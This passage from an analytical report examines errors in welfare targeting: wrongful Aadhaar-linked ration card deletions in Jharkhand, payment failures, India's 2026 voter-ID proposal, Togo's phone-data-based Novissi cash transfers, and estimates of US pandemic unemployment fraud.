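Muralidharan and colleagues examined the deletions using data they collected after their experiment on fingerprint checks. They report the result in a footnote and call it "purely descriptive". In the ten districts they studied, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018. The news site NewsClick reports a total of 2,449,610 cards in those districts, so the state deleted 5.9 per cent of them, about three times the share it had removed in the previous two years. It deleted 36 per cent of unseeded cards and only 2 per cent of seeded ones.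 About 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households.

That last figure comes from a fairly small sample. According to The Wire, the researchers sampled 3,901 cards, of which the state had cancelled 213, and 26 of those 213 turned out to be fake. The true share of cancelled cards that were genuine could therefore be four or five percentage points higher or lower. Even at the low end, more than four in five cancelled cards belonged to real households. If 88 per cent is right, about 127,000 real households lost their cards in those ten districts.

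PTI's *90 pc ration cards cancelled in J'kand genuine* quotes the study's definition of ghosts as "households that could not be traced", so "genuine" means only that a family existed, not that it was entitled to rations. The Wire's report that the genuine households all "qualified" for subsidised grain goes further than the evidence. Some may have been too well off, although Drèze and colleagues expect that these were few, since most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. The definition could also misclassify a family that had moved away for work as a ghost.

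At its earlier pace, the state would have removed about 2 per cent of cards anyway, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as a death or a move, so the mass cancellation is better judged by the other 4 per cent.

A high share of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, largely because ghosts were rare. At most 30 in every 1,000 cards were fake in early 2017, and the state deleted 59 in every 1,000. Even if it had found every ghost, about half of the cards it deleted would have belonged to real families. The survey's figures imply that it found only about seven ghosts per 1,000 cards. Cards without a linked Aadhaar number were more likely to belong to ghosts, which gave officials some reason to investigate them but far too little to cancel them without a visit.

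The state could not have detected the problem from its own measure of progress, the share of cards with at least one Aadhaar number. That share rose from about 93 or 94 per cent in October 2016 to more than 99 per cent in May 2018. It rises when a family links its card, but also when the state deletes a family that has not. If 90 cards in 100 are linked and an official cancels five of the others, the share rises to nearly 95 per cent without any family linking a card.

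The best-known case is Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district who died on 28 September 2017. Activists and neighbours said that she had starved after her family lost its rations, while the government blamed malaria. The cause of death is still disputed, but The Wire reports that the state's food minister confirmed that the family's ration card had been cancelled because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

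Jharkhand's drive was part of a national one. IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing* reports, citing figures given to Parliament in February 2018, that officials across India detected and deleted 27.5 million fake ration cards between 2013 and 2017, including 453,000 in Jharkhand. If other states labelled cards as fake in the way Jharkhand did, this total counts the cards they cancelled and is a poor measure of how many ghost beneficiaries they found.

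Officials also deleted job cards, which workers needed to take part in India's rural work scheme, known as MGNREGA until the government replaced it. A survey of 2,907 workers in eight Jharkhand villages between May 2019 and February 2020 found that officials had deleted the cards of more than 40 per cent. The researchers applied a stricter test than the ration card study, counting a deleted card as genuine only if the worker was alive, lived in the village, had no other job card and was willing to do the work. By that test, 57 per cent of the deleted cards were genuine. Eight villages can't represent a state, but the figure suggests that wrongful deletion was common even by the stricter standard.

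Jharkhand has since begun treating disuse as a sign of a ghost beneficiary. In August 2025 it was cancelling "silent" cards, which nobody had used for more than six months. Deshabhimani's *Jharkhand Government Declares Over 50,000 Ration Cards Invalid in East Singhbhum* (2025) reports that officials in that district flagged 164,237 cardholders, struck off 50,323 after verification and found 576 eligible. The other 113,338 were neither struck off nor found eligible.

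Officials found that only about 1 per cent of the flags they had ruled on were wrong. Long disuse may well be a better sign of a ghost than a missing number, since a family that collects nothing for half a year has often moved away. But these officials were checking their own list, and no independent survey of the people they struck off has been reported. A card also goes unused when its holder's fingerprints never match, as happened to Ganga Devi, a widow in Rajasthan.

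### Missing links and false links

The amount of checking a department needs depends on why it links its records to Aadhaar. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*, point out that if ghost beneficiaries are the main problem, it may be enough to link each record to Aadhaar once, or to verify people again every few years. Officials can also use linked records to compare lists, for example by checking a list of poor households against the government payroll to find employees who are not entitled to the benefit.

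The same review counts 183 central government schemes that use Aadhaar and another 301 uses by the states. The number of people who could lose benefits under a linking rule depends on how many have linked records when it takes effect. In about 2017, 82 per cent of cooking gas subsidy beneficiaries had records linked to Aadhaar, but only 51 per cent of pensioners did. If the government had then cancelled every unlinked pension, as Jharkhand's chief secretary threatened to do with ration cards, about half of the country's pensioners would have lost their pensions.

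When records have no shared number, a computer has to match them by details such as name, age and address. Suppose a widow appears as Laxmi Devi on the ration list and as Lakshmi Devi in another database. A program that requires identical spelling will not link the two records, and an official may conclude that she does not exist. A program that allows small differences in spelling will link them, but it may also link her to a different Lakshmi Devi who owns a car or died last year. The widow would then be wrongly recorded as dead or too rich for rations.

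As in de-duplication, a false match here can exclude a genuine person, but so can a missed match. Officials therefore cannot avoid wrongful exclusion by loosening or tightening the matching rule, and have to check with the person before they act.

Some states have built large systems for this sort of comparison. Telangana's Samagra Vedika and Haryana's family ID, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, combine records from different departments to help decide which households qualify for benefits. Because a false match looks the same as a correct one in the database, finding out how often such a system is wrong requires visiting a sample of the people it has rejected, as the researchers did in Jharkhand.

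Sometimes another government database already contains evidence of a mistake. In the online journal IDR, Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, which studies welfare delivery, describe a worker in Andhra Pradesh whom they call Rama Rao. Officials deleted his job card because he had not met the requirements for Aadhaar-based payment, and the rural work database then listed him as dead. He was still collecting his grain in person from the ration shop every month. The shop's sales records would have shown that somebody was using his ration card, which would have given officials good reason to visit him before listing him as dead.

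Kuruva and Buddha argue that deletions spread easily between databases while corrections do not. Their own example only partly supports this, since Rama Rao's supposed death never reached the ration system. Their point about corrections is stronger. No step in the process triggers the next, so a person with a faulty Aadhaar record may have to correct it, then sort out the link to the bank account, and then ask each programme's office to restore the entry.

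The Aadhaar record may also have been wrong from the start. Kuruva and Buddha describe a 17-year-old from a tribal village, whom they call Ganesh, whose Aadhaar card had the right photograph but another person's name, father's name and date of birth. The mistake dated from his Aadhaar enrolment, but his family did not notice it until he applied to a college, which turned him away. Copying his Aadhaar details exactly into a welfare list would have carried over all three errors. Most discussions of seeding, however, treat Aadhaar as the reliable record and the welfare list as the one with the spelling mistakes.

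### How a payment finds a bank account

A department can pay a person by Aadhaar number without knowing the account number. The recipient first asks a bank to link the Aadhaar number to an account. The bank stores the link in its own records and reports it to the NPCI mapper, which lists the bank that should receive payments for each number. On payment day the department sends a list of Aadhaar numbers and amounts. NPCI looks up the bank for each number and forwards the payment, and the bank credits the linked account.

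The link therefore has to exist both at the bank and in the mapper. A bank may have a customer's Aadhaar number on file from an identity check but not have reported it to the mapper, so the customer believes the account is linked and the payment still fails. If the customer later links an account at another bank, the new entry replaces the old one and the next payment goes to the new account. This is convenient for people who meant to switch, but someone who signed a form without understanding it may keep checking the old account and conclude that the government has not paid.

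The best data on how often each step fails come from PM-Kisan payments in East Godavari. In The Wire, Aarushi Gupta of Dvara Research and Siraj Hussain, a former agriculture secretary, describe how researchers collected the records of 39,655 farmers there from the scheme's public dashboard. All of them had registered, and none had received a single instalment by December 2020. The dashboard gave a reason for most of the failures:

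| Recorded reason | Share | Farmers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar-related error | 51% | 20,200 |
| "Correction is pending at state" | 19% | 7,500 |
| Bank-related error | 5.3% | 2,100 |
| All others | 25% | 9,800 |

The Aadhaar-related errors included numbers missing from the NPCI mapper and duplicate Aadhaar records. The bank-related errors included invalid account numbers and closed accounts. On these figures, Aadhaar errors blocked nearly ten times as many farmers as bank errors did.

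The true gap could be smaller or larger, because the 19 per cent whose corrections were pending may have had either kind of error. Gupta and Hussain add that district officials had the authority to approve such corrections, so these farmers were apparently waiting for the state unnecessarily.

The researchers relied on the dashboard's reasons and did not visit the farmers. A missing mapper entry is almost certainly an obstacle for a real person. A duplicate record is harder to interpret, because the system may have confused two farmers or correctly caught one who registered twice. Some of the 51 per cent were therefore probably not exclusion errors. But the analysis also left out farmers whose payments stopped after one or more instalments, so it does not cover every failure in the district.

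Recipients often don't know what caused a failure. Dvara and Haqdarshak, an organisation that helps people apply for benefits, surveyed about 1,400 people in Assam, Andhra Pradesh and Chhattisgarh between March and December 2021. Of the 1,248 who reported a problem in processing or payment, 51 per cent could not say what caused it. Another 18 per cent named an error in their bank or Aadhaar details, and 10 per cent had trouble with the documents a scheme required.

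The survey shows why failed payments persist. A farmer who doesn't know whether the fault lies with the bank, the Aadhaar record or the state has to try each office in turn, and the first may correctly tell him the fault isn't there. Everyone in the survey had experienced some difficulty, so it can't be used to estimate how common failed payments are. In July 2019, well over a year before the East Godavari data, the finance ministry had told banks to take steps to reduce these failures.

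### The 2026 proposal to add voter ID

On 30 October 2026 Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for village councils (panchayati raj), told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for identifying beneficiaries. Choubey (2026) reports in *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now* that Singh said they would instead need a biometric check and their voter ID number. His reason was that enrolment centres are now everywhere and can make an Aadhaar card for anyone within five minutes.

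He repeated the plan on 3 November, then revised it on 6 November after strong criticism. IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026) quotes his clarification that voter ID numbers and biometric verification "have also been added" alongside Aadhaar. According to Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026), no formal order had followed by 16 November.

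It isn't clear what an order would cover. Singh made the announcement while presenting a new scheme for village councils, but Nair (2026), in *Congress terms voter ID rule for welfare scheme benefits access ‘rights chori’*, notes that Singh's ministry does not itself run schemes that pay individuals. The rule might apply to very few people, or it might later be extended to rations and pensions, as opposition leader Rahul Gandhi fears.

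The government argues that every rupee should reach the right person without a middleman taking a share. Singh has a point about Aadhaar's weaknesses. Governance Now reports that Delhi had 128 Aadhaar numbers for every 100 adults in 2015, which UIDAI attributed to migration and outdated census figures. It also reports that UIDAI has been slow to cancel the numbers of people who have died. But a surplus of numbers is not evidence that anyone is collecting benefits with them. Singh did not estimate how much fraud a voter ID would stop, and it would not stop quantity fraud by middlemen.

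E. A. S. Sarma, a former finance ministry official, told Governance Now that the plan violated the Aadhaar Act, which Parliament passed to identify welfare recipients. This legal objection applies mainly to the first version of the plan, in which voter ID would have replaced Aadhaar. The clarification weakens it but makes the practical objection more serious, because people would now have to satisfy both systems.

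The practical objection is that the voter roll covers fewer people than Aadhaar. Aadhaar is open to all residents, including children, while only adult citizens can register to vote. Each voter can register in only one constituency, so a migrant worker may have no valid entry where he lives. India has also been revising its rolls through the Special Intensive Revision, which by Governance Now's count has removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people. Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party argues that tying benefits to the revised rolls would exclude people "on a massive scale".

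Not all of the 130 million removals were mistakes, just as not all of the names deleted in Jharkhand were ghosts. A revision is supposed to remove voters who have died or moved, and the total does not show how many of the others were eligible. For welfare, though, even a correct removal can do harm. Someone who has moved to another constituency should come off the old roll, but she keeps her right to a pension however long it takes her to get onto the new one.

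The effect of adding a second document depends on whether people must have both or may use either. Suppose that 3 per cent of entitled people have a problem with Aadhaar and 5 per cent are missing from the voter roll. A scheme that requires both documents excludes between 5 and 8 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A scheme that accepts either excludes only people with both problems, who make up at most 3 per cent and could be close to zero. Singh's wording on 6 November suggests that people would need both.

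In a letter to the minister dated 12 November, Citizens for Fraternity Forum welcomed measures against misuse but asked for a public assurance that a person's place on the voter roll will not become a condition for benefits, according to The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026). The group also asked for other ways to prove identity when a document is missing or a biometric check fails. Under such a rule, a voter ID could still serve as a fallback for people whose Aadhaar records are wrong.

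## Transfers paid by mobile phone

India checks welfare recipients against a national biometric register. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had no such register when the pandemic began, and no list of poor households. Its government used voter cards to identify people and sent emergency cash to their phones. No one was excluded because of a worn fingerprint, but people could miss out if they had no phone, could not complete the registration menu, or used their phones in a way that made them look better off than they were.

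### How Novissi worked

Togo's government launched the programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), on 8 April 2020, about a month after the country's first COVID-19 cases. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Applicants dialled a short code, which worked on even the most basic phone, and answered a few questions in a text menu. The system then looked up their voter number in a register, updated in late 2019, that recorded each voter's home area and occupation. People qualified if the register listed a home in the capital region, Greater Lomé, and an informal occupation such as hairdresser or taxi driver. For three months, the programme paid women about $22.50 a month and men about $20 into mobile money accounts.

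The government could register and pay people without meeting them. On the first day it counted 4.4 million registration attempts, more than the 3.6 million names on the voter register. Many people must therefore have tried more than once. About 510,000 people received money in this phase.

In November 2020 the government extended Novissi to rural areas with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. It wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. Applicants still needed a voter card and a SIM card, but their occupation no longer mattered. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports that women received about $15.50 a month and men about $13. If a recipient had no mobile money account, the programme opened one automatically.

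In the first three months 181,028 people registered, and 49,083 qualified. A lottery assigned 27,673 of these to receive five monthly payments immediately and the other 21,410 to receive the same total from June 2021. The first group reported slightly better food security and mental health than those still waiting. By August 2021 the rural phase had paid 138,589 people.

### Predicting poverty from phone records

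The researchers chose the cantons using published wealth estimates, which an algorithm had produced from satellite images for every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square. To choose people within the cantons, they needed to know how people in poverty use their phones.

In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute phoned subscribers who seemed to live in the eligible cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews. Interviewers asked about household members and belongings, and a proxy means test estimated daily consumption from the answers. The country's two phone operators supplied records from March to September 2020 showing when each subscriber called or texted, whom they contacted, which phone tower carried the call, and how much mobile data and mobile money they used. The researchers used these records to calculate roughly a thousand measures per subscriber, such as the number of contacts and the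 share of calls made at night.

A machine-learning model then learned which patterns of phone use went with low estimated consumption. The researchers used it to score all subscribers, including the millions nobody had interviewed. The programme paid registrants in the chosen cantons whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. The budget covered about 29 per cent of registrants.

Much of the model's information was about location. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A version that used only data on where people made their calls reached 0.35.

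The model was also trained on an estimate of poverty from a proxy means test, because consumption takes too long to measure over the phone. In a national survey, the test explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The accuracy figures for rural Novissi therefore measure how well the model identified people who scored as poor on the proxy means test, some of whom were probably not among the poorest.

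### How accurate the predictions were

Aiken and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing 29 per cent of people and checked how many of the poorest 29 per cent each one missed. They did this for the rural programme, using the 2020 phone survey, and for a hypothetical national programme, using a 2018–19 household survey that measured consumption directly.

| Method of selection | Exclusion error, rural Novissi | Exclusion error, imaginary national programme |
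|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Index of household assets* | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard* | not measured | 40% |
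| Proxy means test* | not measured | 37% |

*Togo could not use these methods in 2020 because they require a registry of all households.

The phone model missed more than half of the poorest people, but every other method available to the government for the rural programme missed more. The rule the government had used in Lomé would have done worse in the countryside than a lottery. That rule favoured people whose work the lockdown had stopped, and they were not necessarily the poorest.

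A household registry would have allowed much better selection. Nationally, the proxy means test missed 37 per cent of the poorest people and phone records missed 50 per cent. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers fitted and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, and such tests become less accurate over time.

The study's headline result, that phone records cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing recipients by area, combines figures for the rural Novissi programme and a hypothetical national one. The 4 per cent comes from the national programme. For the rural programme, the reduction was 13 per cent compared with choosing prefectures and 21 per cent compared with choosing cantons. *Poverty Mapping*, a 2026 review, is one of several summaries that repeat the 4 to 21 per cent range, and it applies the whole range to rural Novissi.

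There were as many places as people in the target group, so 53 per cent of those selected were also outside the poorest 29 per cent. Most of these people were still poor. About 87 per cent of everyone the model selected was below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, compared with 76 per cent of everyone surveyed. In most of the mistakes, a poor person received money instead of a poorer one. Dividing the $4 million budget equally among the 154,238 people who had registered by then would have given each about $26 in total.

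The model's advantage depended on recent data. The researchers repeated the test with a model and phone records about 18 months out of date, using only people who had been on the network in both 2019 and 2020. With current data, the exclusion error in this group was 49 per cent. It rose to 54 per cent with an old model and to 56 per cent when the phone records were old as well, almost as high as the 57 per cent from choosing the poorest prefectures. A real programme with old records would also have had no score for 21 per cent of the 2020 respondents, because their numbers were not on the network in 2019.

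*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that phone records reveal some kinds of hardship much better than others. In the same tests across Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, the correlation between predicted and surveyed household wealth ranged from 0.20 in one rural Afghan province to 0.59 in Togo. For food security, it never exceeded 0.17. The models were also less accurate within rural areas than across a whole country, partly because it is easier to tell a city dweller from a villager than one villager from another. Choosing recipients by area has the same weakness, and it lost more accuracy in rural Togo, so phone records still performed better there.

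In the Novissi trial, too, surveys detected an improvement in recipients' food security, but predictions from their phone records did not. Phone data can give governments some help in finding people who have been poor for years, but there is little evidence so far that it can identify people who lost their income last month.

### Six ways to miss the money

The model was only the last of six points at which a poor person could drop out. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people got past each one:

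| Requirement | Share who met it | Group measured |
|---|---|---|
| Have a voter card | 83–98% | Adults in Togo |
| Have access to a phone | 50–85% | Low figure: rural people who own one; high figure: people with one in the household |
| Have used the SIM recently | 72–97% | People who registered |
| Try to register | 35–46% | Registered voters in eligible cantons |
| Complete the registration | 72% | People who tried |
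| Be selected by the model | 47% | The poorest 29% of surveyed phone users |

If the six rates could simply be multiplied, the result would be 3.5 per cent with the low figures and 12.6 per cent with the high ones, which would mean that the programme missed between 87 and 96 per cent of the poorest people.

This calculation counts the lack of a phone twice. To get the attempt rate, the researchers divided the number of registration attempts by the number of registered voters in the eligible cantons. That total includes voters without phones, most of whom could not try. Suppose that 100 voters live in a village, 60 have access to a phone and 40 try to register. The attempt rate is 40 per cent, which already accounts for the people without phones. Multiplying it by the 60 per cent with access gives 24 people, although 40 tried. Without the phone row, the product for Novissi rises to between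 7 and 15 per cent.

Even the corrected product assumes that the remaining steps are unrelated, which they were not. In the phone survey, about 60 per cent of the poorest people tried to register, compared with 45 per cent of everyone. The model was also better at recognising the poor people who registered than poor phone users in general. The researchers therefore followed the same survey respondents through the successive steps:

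| Poorest 29% of surveyed phone users | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| Had a voter card | 99.8% |
| Tried to register | 60.4% |
| Completed the registration | 47.5% |
| Selected by the model | 28.8% |

About 29 per cent of the poorest phone users were included, so the exclusion error among them was 71 per cent. This estimate is better than the product of the six rates, but it leaves out people without phones because the survey took place by phone.

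Everyone in the table had access to a phone, so here it is reasonable to multiply by the rate of phone access to estimate the share of all the poorest people the programme reached. In 2018–19, 77 per cent of rural households had a phone. If the same share of the poorest people could use one, the programme would have reached about 22 per cent of the poorest. If only people who owned a phone could take part, and the poorest people owned phones at the rural average of 50 per cent, it would have reached 14 per cent. The exclusion error for all the poorest people would then be roughly 78 to 86 per cent. Phone ownership had probably grown by late 2020, which would lower this estimate, but the poorest people were less likely than average to have a phone, which would raise it.

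The table also suggests that registering more people could have helped about as much as perfecting the model. The programme would have reached 47.5 per cent of the poorest phone users with a perfect model and the same registrations, and about 47 per cent with the same model and every phone user registered. Increasing registration was probably easier, although the programme had already publicised the scheme through radio, text messages, field teams and community leaders, and four in ten of the poorest phone users still never tried to register.

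Many people who tried to register found it hard. Applicants had to read a text menu and answer five questions on a keypad, and a successful registration took four attempts on average. Of the 245,454 subscribers who started, 68,937 never finished. Some of them lived outside the eligible cantons and would not have qualified.

### Women, shared phones and new SIM cards

In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone in 2018–19, compared with 71 per cent of men. The difference matters because Novissi paid individuals, and paid women more than men.

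*Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that the approach did not unfairly disadvantage women. The scoring model was no more likely to exclude a poor woman by mistake than a poor man, but the researchers tested this only on household heads whose phone numbers appeared in the operators' records, which left out women without phones. Women made up 23 per cent of the people in the rural phone survey and 21 per cent of those who would have passed every step, so most of the imbalance existed before anyone dialled the short code.

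Several people could register on one phone, but each needed their own SIM card because a SIM could be linked to only one voter number. A woman who owned no phone could buy a SIM, put it in her husband's phone and register.

In the rural phase, though, this solution could fail because the model scored only SIMs that had been used to make at least one call or send one text between March and September 2020. A SIM bought in November to register for Novissi therefore had no score. The operators' records contained no match for 27 per cent of the SIMs registered in November and December. Aiken and colleagues suggest that many of these were new or were spare cards that families rarely used. People who followed the registration rules could thus fail a requirement unrelated to how poor they were.

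Getting a SIM can be difficult too, because many governments require mobile users to prove their identity. A person without papers may have to use a relative's SIM, which leaves the relative in control of the account. Under Novissi's rule, only one of the two could then register with that SIM.

A phone number also does not reliably identify the person who answers. Aiken and colleagues report that when interviewers called Novissi registrants in May 2021 and asked for them by name, the registrant took the survey in 83 per cent of cases and somebody else did in the rest. A programme that sends a payment notice or a security code to a phone therefore cannot assume that the intended recipient will read it, although the survey result does not mean that somebody else kept the money.

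### From the account to cash

All of Novissi's exclusion figures cover only the selection stage. A selected person still had to open the mobile money menu, enter a PIN and find an agent with enough cash.

Mobile money was new to many recipients. J-PAL credits Novissi as a whole with more than 170,000 new mobile money accounts. Automatic account opening removes one obstacle, but the account's owner may never have used a PIN. If she forgets it, she cannot withdraw her money until she resets it, even though the government's records show a successful payment. If she asks the agent to enter it, she can get her cash, but the agent then knows her PIN and could steal from her.

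Novissi's researchers did not publish a failure rate for withdrawals. The nearest measurement is from the Kenyan food-aid scheme in the first section, where agents sometimes ran short of cash. That scheme served a different population several years earlier, so its rate cannot simply be added to Togo's.

### Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Malawi

The harm from missing phones varies considerably between countries. In Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested phone records against a programme that had chosen its "ultra-poor" beneficiaries through village meetings and home visits. Among 535 households with matching phone records, a model based on those records missed 58 per cent of the ultra-poor, compared with 51 per cent for an index of household assets and 55 per cent for a survey of consumption.

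Among all the households surveyed, however, 72 per cent of the ultra-poor owned a phone, compared with 88 per cent of the others. When the researchers added households without phones and put them at the bottom of the list, the phone method was barely better than choosing at random. With these households at the top, the method ranked households almost as well as the surveys did.

The second result would have been hard to apply within the programme's budget. About 16 per cent of households had no phone, and the programme had room for only about 5.5 per cent of households. Those without phones would have taken every place, leaving none to be assigned using the model. By the survey's ownership rates, only about one in eight households without a phone was ultra-poor, so the exclusion error would have been close to 87 per cent. Giving priority to people without phones works better in a programme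 that can afford to pay all of them and still have money left.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, studied a 2023 programme in Bangladesh in which GiveDirectly and the government gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar. They could match 94 per cent of surveyed households to phone records, compared with 68 per cent in Togo's 2018–19 survey. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers in Bangladesh collected the numbers of all adults in a household, while the Togolese survey asked for only one number. But the households in Togo that gave no phone number were clearly poorer, consuming $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

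The Bangladeshi study also compared phone records with the two usual ways of finding poor people. A proxy means test was the most accurate, followed by phone records and then by meetings at which neighbours ranked one another's households. The neighbours were more likely to choose widows and widowers, who may not count as especially needy when need is measured only by consumption. Some of the neighbours' apparent errors may therefore reflect a different idea of who deserves help.

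Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based selection, though less accurate, would do the most good in up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes, because scoring each additional person costs so little. The Afghan study put the cost of a proxy means test at about $4 per household. That would have taken 4 per cent of the Afghan programme's budget, because the programme gave large benefits to a few families. Rural Novissi had only about $26 for each person who registered, so at the same price the test would have taken about 15 per cent of its budget. Asking people in person for permission to use their phone records reduces the saving.

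Phone data can also save time. J-PAL reports that in a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, digital targeting cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and cut operating costs by 40 per cent. The pilot reached 12,800 households, but J-PAL does not report what share of eligible households it missed.

After the Bangladeshi programme, GiveDirectly concluded that future schemes should combine phone data with in-person work, because women, disabled people and the very poorest are the least likely to own a phone. The in-person work need not cost much where few people lack phone records. In a district of 100,000 households, visiting every household at $4 each would cost $400,000, while visiting only the 6 per cent without phone records would cost $24,000. At Togo's match rate, the smaller set of visits would cost about $130,000. Finding these households is harder, because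 the programme has no number to call. In Bangladesh, researchers had a list because they had gone door to door before the programme began.

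## How much fraud there is, and who commits it

Governments defend fingerprint scanners, linked databases and registration checks largely as protection against fraud. How much money these checks can save depends on who commits the fraud. It may be an outsider who claims a benefit in a stranger's name, an applicant who uses their own name but lies about their income, or an insider, such as a ration dealer, a mobile-money agent or a charity employee, who takes benefits meant for someone else. Identity checks work best against outsiders, who committed much of the fraud in American pandemic relief, and do much less against insiders, who took most of the stolen grain in India.

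### What an identity check can stop

Dodaro (2023), in *Unemployment Insurance*, his testimony to Congress as head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, lists the methods that investigators had found in pandemic unemployment fraud. Some people claimed with stolen or invented identities. Others lied about their income or work, claimed in several states at once, or claimed from prison. Some government employees used their positions to get benefits for themselves or others. An identity check would have stopped only some of this:

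| Who commits the fraud | Method | Would an identity check stop it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Claims in a stolen or invented name | Usually, unless stolen data are enough to pass | Looking for bank accounts or email addresses shared by many claims |
| Applicant | Lies about income or work | No | Tax and employer records |
| Applicant | Claims in two states | Only if the states compare their lists | A shared database |
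| Insider | Invents a ghost beneficiary | Often, if somebody must appear in person | Visits to a sample of recipients |
| Insider | Gives a real recipient too little | No | Asking recipients what they received |

Applicants who misstate their situation pass an identity check because they are who they claim to be. Such misstatements are the usual kind of unemployment fraud in ordinary times. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that the state's most common overpayment goes to a worker who finds a job and keeps claiming benefits. The state can catch this fairly easily because employers must report new hires.

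Even a scanner that never made a mistake would not stop quantity fraud, in which an agent keeps part of a pensioner's money, because a match confirms who was at the counter but not how much she was paid. A better scanner could even hurt her, since a reliable record of her visit makes it harder for her to dispute the payment. To detect the theft, someone outside the transaction has to ask her how much she received, and she has to feel safe enough to answer.

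### Pandemic unemployment fraud in the United States

American states run unemployment insurance under federal supervision. In March 2020 Congress added several federally funded emergency programmes. One, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered self-employed people and others whom the regular programme leaves out. Another added $600 a week to almost every claim until the end of July 2020.

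GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or about 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid. The auditors compared a sample of payments with federal databases to look for signs of fraud. According to The Washington Times (2023), they counted a payment as fraudulent only if the recipient was dead or the payment showed several of these signs, and reviewers also examined the sampled payments by hand. The auditors then used imputation (estimating unmeasured values from measured ones) and a statistical model of claims and economic conditions to estimate the total for all 53 state and territorial systems.

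The Labor Department, which supervises the states, replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department objected that GAO had extrapolated from a small sample, and wanted the result called an estimate of "fraud risk".

The objection has some merit. GAO's 95 per cent confidence interval allows for the size and design of its sample, but not for reviewers mistaking honest claims for false ones. A woman's claim may look suspicious because a criminal has already used her Social Security number in another state. The method can also miss fraud, because a decorator who claims under his own name and lies about losing work may show none of the signs GAO looked for. GAO's director of forensic audits, Seto Bagdoyan, says in Federal News Network's *This line of federal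 improper spending is among the most galling* that the estimate is probably too low, because his team could not sample from the full range of fraudulent cases.

An earlier, cruder calculation also makes a figure far below $100 billion hard to defend. In December 2022 GAO took the low end of the Labor Department's 2021 fraud rate for the regular programme, applied it to all pandemic unemployment spending, and got more than $60 billion. Dodaro warned that this extrapolation had serious limits. One was that it treated PUA as no more vulnerable than the regular programme, whereas GAO later found higher fraud rates in PUA. Some private estimates put fraud at nearly half of the roughly $900 billion spent, three or more times GAO's later estimate.

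The Labor Department has since become much less cautious. Winnipeg Free Press' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the department, under a different administration, threatened to withhold administrative funds from states that failed to act against fraud. The department partly blamed weak identity verification for what it called "unprecedented fraud".

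States have confirmed far less fraud than GAO estimates. By May 2023 they had reported $55.8 billion in overpayments, of which they classed $5.3 billion as fraud, about 4 to 5 per cent of GAO's estimate. A state has to investigate a payment and give the claimant a chance to respond before it can record an overpayment, so the gap is not good evidence that GAO was wrong.

The confirmed total depends heavily on how much effort each state put into investigating and recording fraud. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of PUA, lists $876 million in confirmed PUA fraud, not counting the weekly supplement. Colorado reported $378 million of this, or 43 per cent, although it received only 2 per cent of the programme's money. California received about a quarter of the money and reported $2.5 million. Kansas and Connecticut reported nothing. Fraud is very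 unlikely to have been so much more common in Colorado than in California, so Colorado probably investigated and recorded more of its cases.

The states had recovered $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments, which is 23 per cent of the fraud they had confirmed but only about 1 per cent of the fraud GAO estimated. Higher figures often include money that was not recovered fraud. For example, the $6.8 billion that The Washington Times treats as recovered fraud includes repayments by people who had been overpaid by mistake. *Federal UI Improper Payments Recovery Needs Improvements*, a 2025 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found that recovery rates in the pandemic programmes were far below the targets for regular unemployment insurance.

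Few cases reached court. By June 2023, the inspector general's investigators had opened more than 200,000 matters, many of them only complaints, and had helped bring charges against about 1,350 people. Under the laws usually used in these cases, prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so the earliest cases would start to expire in 2025 unless Congress extended the limit.

### Why 35.9 per cent is not a fraud rate

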